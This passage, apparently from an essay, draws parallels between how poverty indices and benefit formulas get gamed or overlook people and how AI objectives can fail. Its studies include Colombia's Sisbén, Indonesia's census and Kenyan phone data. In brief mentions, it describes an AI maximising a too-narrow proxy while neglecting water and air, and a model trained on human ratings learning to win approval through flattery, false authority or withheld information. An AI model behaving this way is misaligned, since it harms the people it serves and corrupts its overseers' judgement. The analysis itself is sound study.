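Growiec and Prettner describe an AI version of this exploit, which they call a "too narrow proxy". The AI maximises some of the things people consume but not others that they need to survive, such as fresh water or breathable air. Producing the missing things uses resources without raising the AI's objective, so it produces as little of them as it can. Changing the weights on the things already in the objective doesn't help, because the missing ones still have a weight of zero.

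Raising the poverty line, or checking the result at several higher lines, takes more people into account. Another option is an index with no cutoff, such as the World Bank's prosperity gap, but it gives very little protection to people above its standard of $28 a day. Halving the income of someone on $56 raises the sum behind the index by 0.5, as much as taking 7 cents from someone on $2. A designer could give richer people more weight, but their gains would then offset larger losses among the poor.

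### False answers

Colombia's Sisbén system scores households from 0 to 100 using a survey of their housing, possessions and schooling, and the government used a cutoff to decide who could receive benefits. In 2011 the economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover reported that an unusual number of households suddenly began to score just below the cutoff at about the time local officials received the scoring formula. The cluster was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were helping families to qualify.

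A trial in Indonesia found much less distortion. During a census of 25 million households to decide who should receive aid, the government added questions in randomly chosen provinces about flat-screen televisions and mobile phone SIM cards. Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna, Benjamin Olken and Sudarno Sumarto reported in 2020 that households in those provinces said they owned fewer televisions in a separate survey six months later. The effect then faded. Television sales didn't change, so some families apparently hid their televisions from the surveyors rather than buying fewer.

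The two results are compatible. In Colombia, the officials who had the formula could calculate which answers would get a family under the cutoff, and some could win votes by getting families under it. In Indonesia, families could only guess how much a television mattered. This suggests keeping the formula secret, but then families can't check whether the government has treated them correctly.

Varying payments by need may increase the temptation to lie. With a cutoff and a fixed payment, a false answer helps a family only if it gets them under the cutoff. If payments rise with predicted poverty, as they do when an algorithm minimises the poverty gap, almost any answer that makes a family look poorer can increase their payment.

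Another remedy is to rely on information that people can't easily change. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* points out that basing payments only on where people live would leave less room for gaming, though this raised the cost by 45% in its simulation. In Togo, replacing the survey answers with satellite images raised the cost by 18%. Satellite images are probably harder for families to falsify than answers about their refrigerator, but the simulation did not test this.

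Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight developed a less drastic method and tested it in Kenya with a smartphone app. An ordinary algorithm gives the most weight to whatever best predicts the outcome, even if it is easy to fake. Suppose people who make few evening calls tend to be poor. Once people learn this, anyone who wants the money can make fewer evening calls, and the number of calls no longer predicts poverty.

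The researchers estimated how hard people find it to change different kinds of phone use, then designed a decision rule that relies less on the kinds that are easy to change. When participants knew the rules and could earn money by gaming them, this rule led to better decisions than an ordinary algorithm did. The rule is somewhat less accurate when nobody is gaming it, and finding out how easily people can change each behaviour adds expense.

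When people grade an AI model's responses, the model can corrupt their judgements. Carroll and colleagues note that training on these judgements may teach the model to win approval by flattering people, sounding authoritative or withholding information. People do approve of such responses, but their approval is no longer good evidence that the responses are good.

### Using several measures at once

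Adding more indices helps only if they miss different things. The headcount, the squared gap and the Watts index all improve when the poorest person dies, so requiring a ministry to improve all three would protect her life no better than requiring it to improve one. Adding a mortality rate would help because it records deaths, which the other indices leave out.

The obvious way to combine the poverty and mortality figures can fail. Baland and colleagues compare three societies, each with four people born in the last two years. In each society, two are alive and not poor. The table shows what happens when the other two are poor or have died.

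| The other two people | Poverty rate among the living | Share who have died early | Average of the two | Baland and colleagues' index, with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both poor | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One poor, one dead | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Both dead | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The average of the poverty rate and the death rate gets worse when the first poor person dies but improves when the second does, because the poverty rate covers only the living while the death rate covers everybody. Changing the weights doesn't remove this inconsistency. The Human Poverty Index, which the United Nations used to publish, had the same problem. Baland and colleagues avoid it by dividing the number of poor people and the number of deaths by the same population.

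A government can also leave the measures separate, as Britain does with its two headline metrics, and let ministers decide between them. But the designer of a training algorithm must decide in advance how much of one measure to give up for another, or set a minimum for each.

### Requiring agreement

A designer can require a policy to be an improvement on every index in a family, rather than on just one. Atkinson's dominance tests work this way. They protect against a badly chosen poverty line or badly chosen weights, but not against a flaw that every index in the family shares. Higgins and Lustig's three-person example passes these tests because all of the indices are anonymous.

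The last of Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives applies the same idea to preferences. A policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as doing nothing from every point of view that the person could come to have. The system then picks a qualifying policy that no alternative could beat from one point of view without being worse from another. For example, this allows a tutor to change a pupil's mind if the pupil would approve both before and after the change.

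The rule may leave the system unable to act. Bob has different views about conspiracy theories in his two states of mind, so the only policy acceptable in both is to do nothing. The rule also needs a list of the states of mind a person could reach. The longer the list, the more likely the person is to object to a policy in at least one of them.

### Limiting the harm to each person

The most direct way to address harm that a total conceals is to limit individual losses. Harm-bounded alignment does this with welfare floors. A government could similarly require that taxes and benefits leave no poor person worse off. If the Brazilian government had known exactly who was losing, compensating them would have cost $676 million a year, about 10% of Bolsa Família's budget. Without that knowledge, it would have had to pay many other people as well.

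Ecuador came close to avoiding such losses without identifying the losers. Its taxes and benefits gave the poor about as much as Brazil's did, as a share of the poverty line, but impoverished only 0.2% of the population. Its poverty gap index fell by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.6 in Brazil. Higgins and Lustig suggest that consumption taxes may explain the difference, because Ecuador exempts food, basic necessities and medicine, while Brazil has almost no such exemptions. But richer people also pay no tax on the exempt goods, so the government has to raise the money elsewhere.

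Strict limits can block good policies. A rule that no poor person may lose anything would block a reform that lifts a million people out of poverty but costs one poor family a dollar. Allowing small losses avoids this, but an optimiser may then impose the largest permitted loss on everyone it can. The designer may therefore also need to limit how many people suffer losses.
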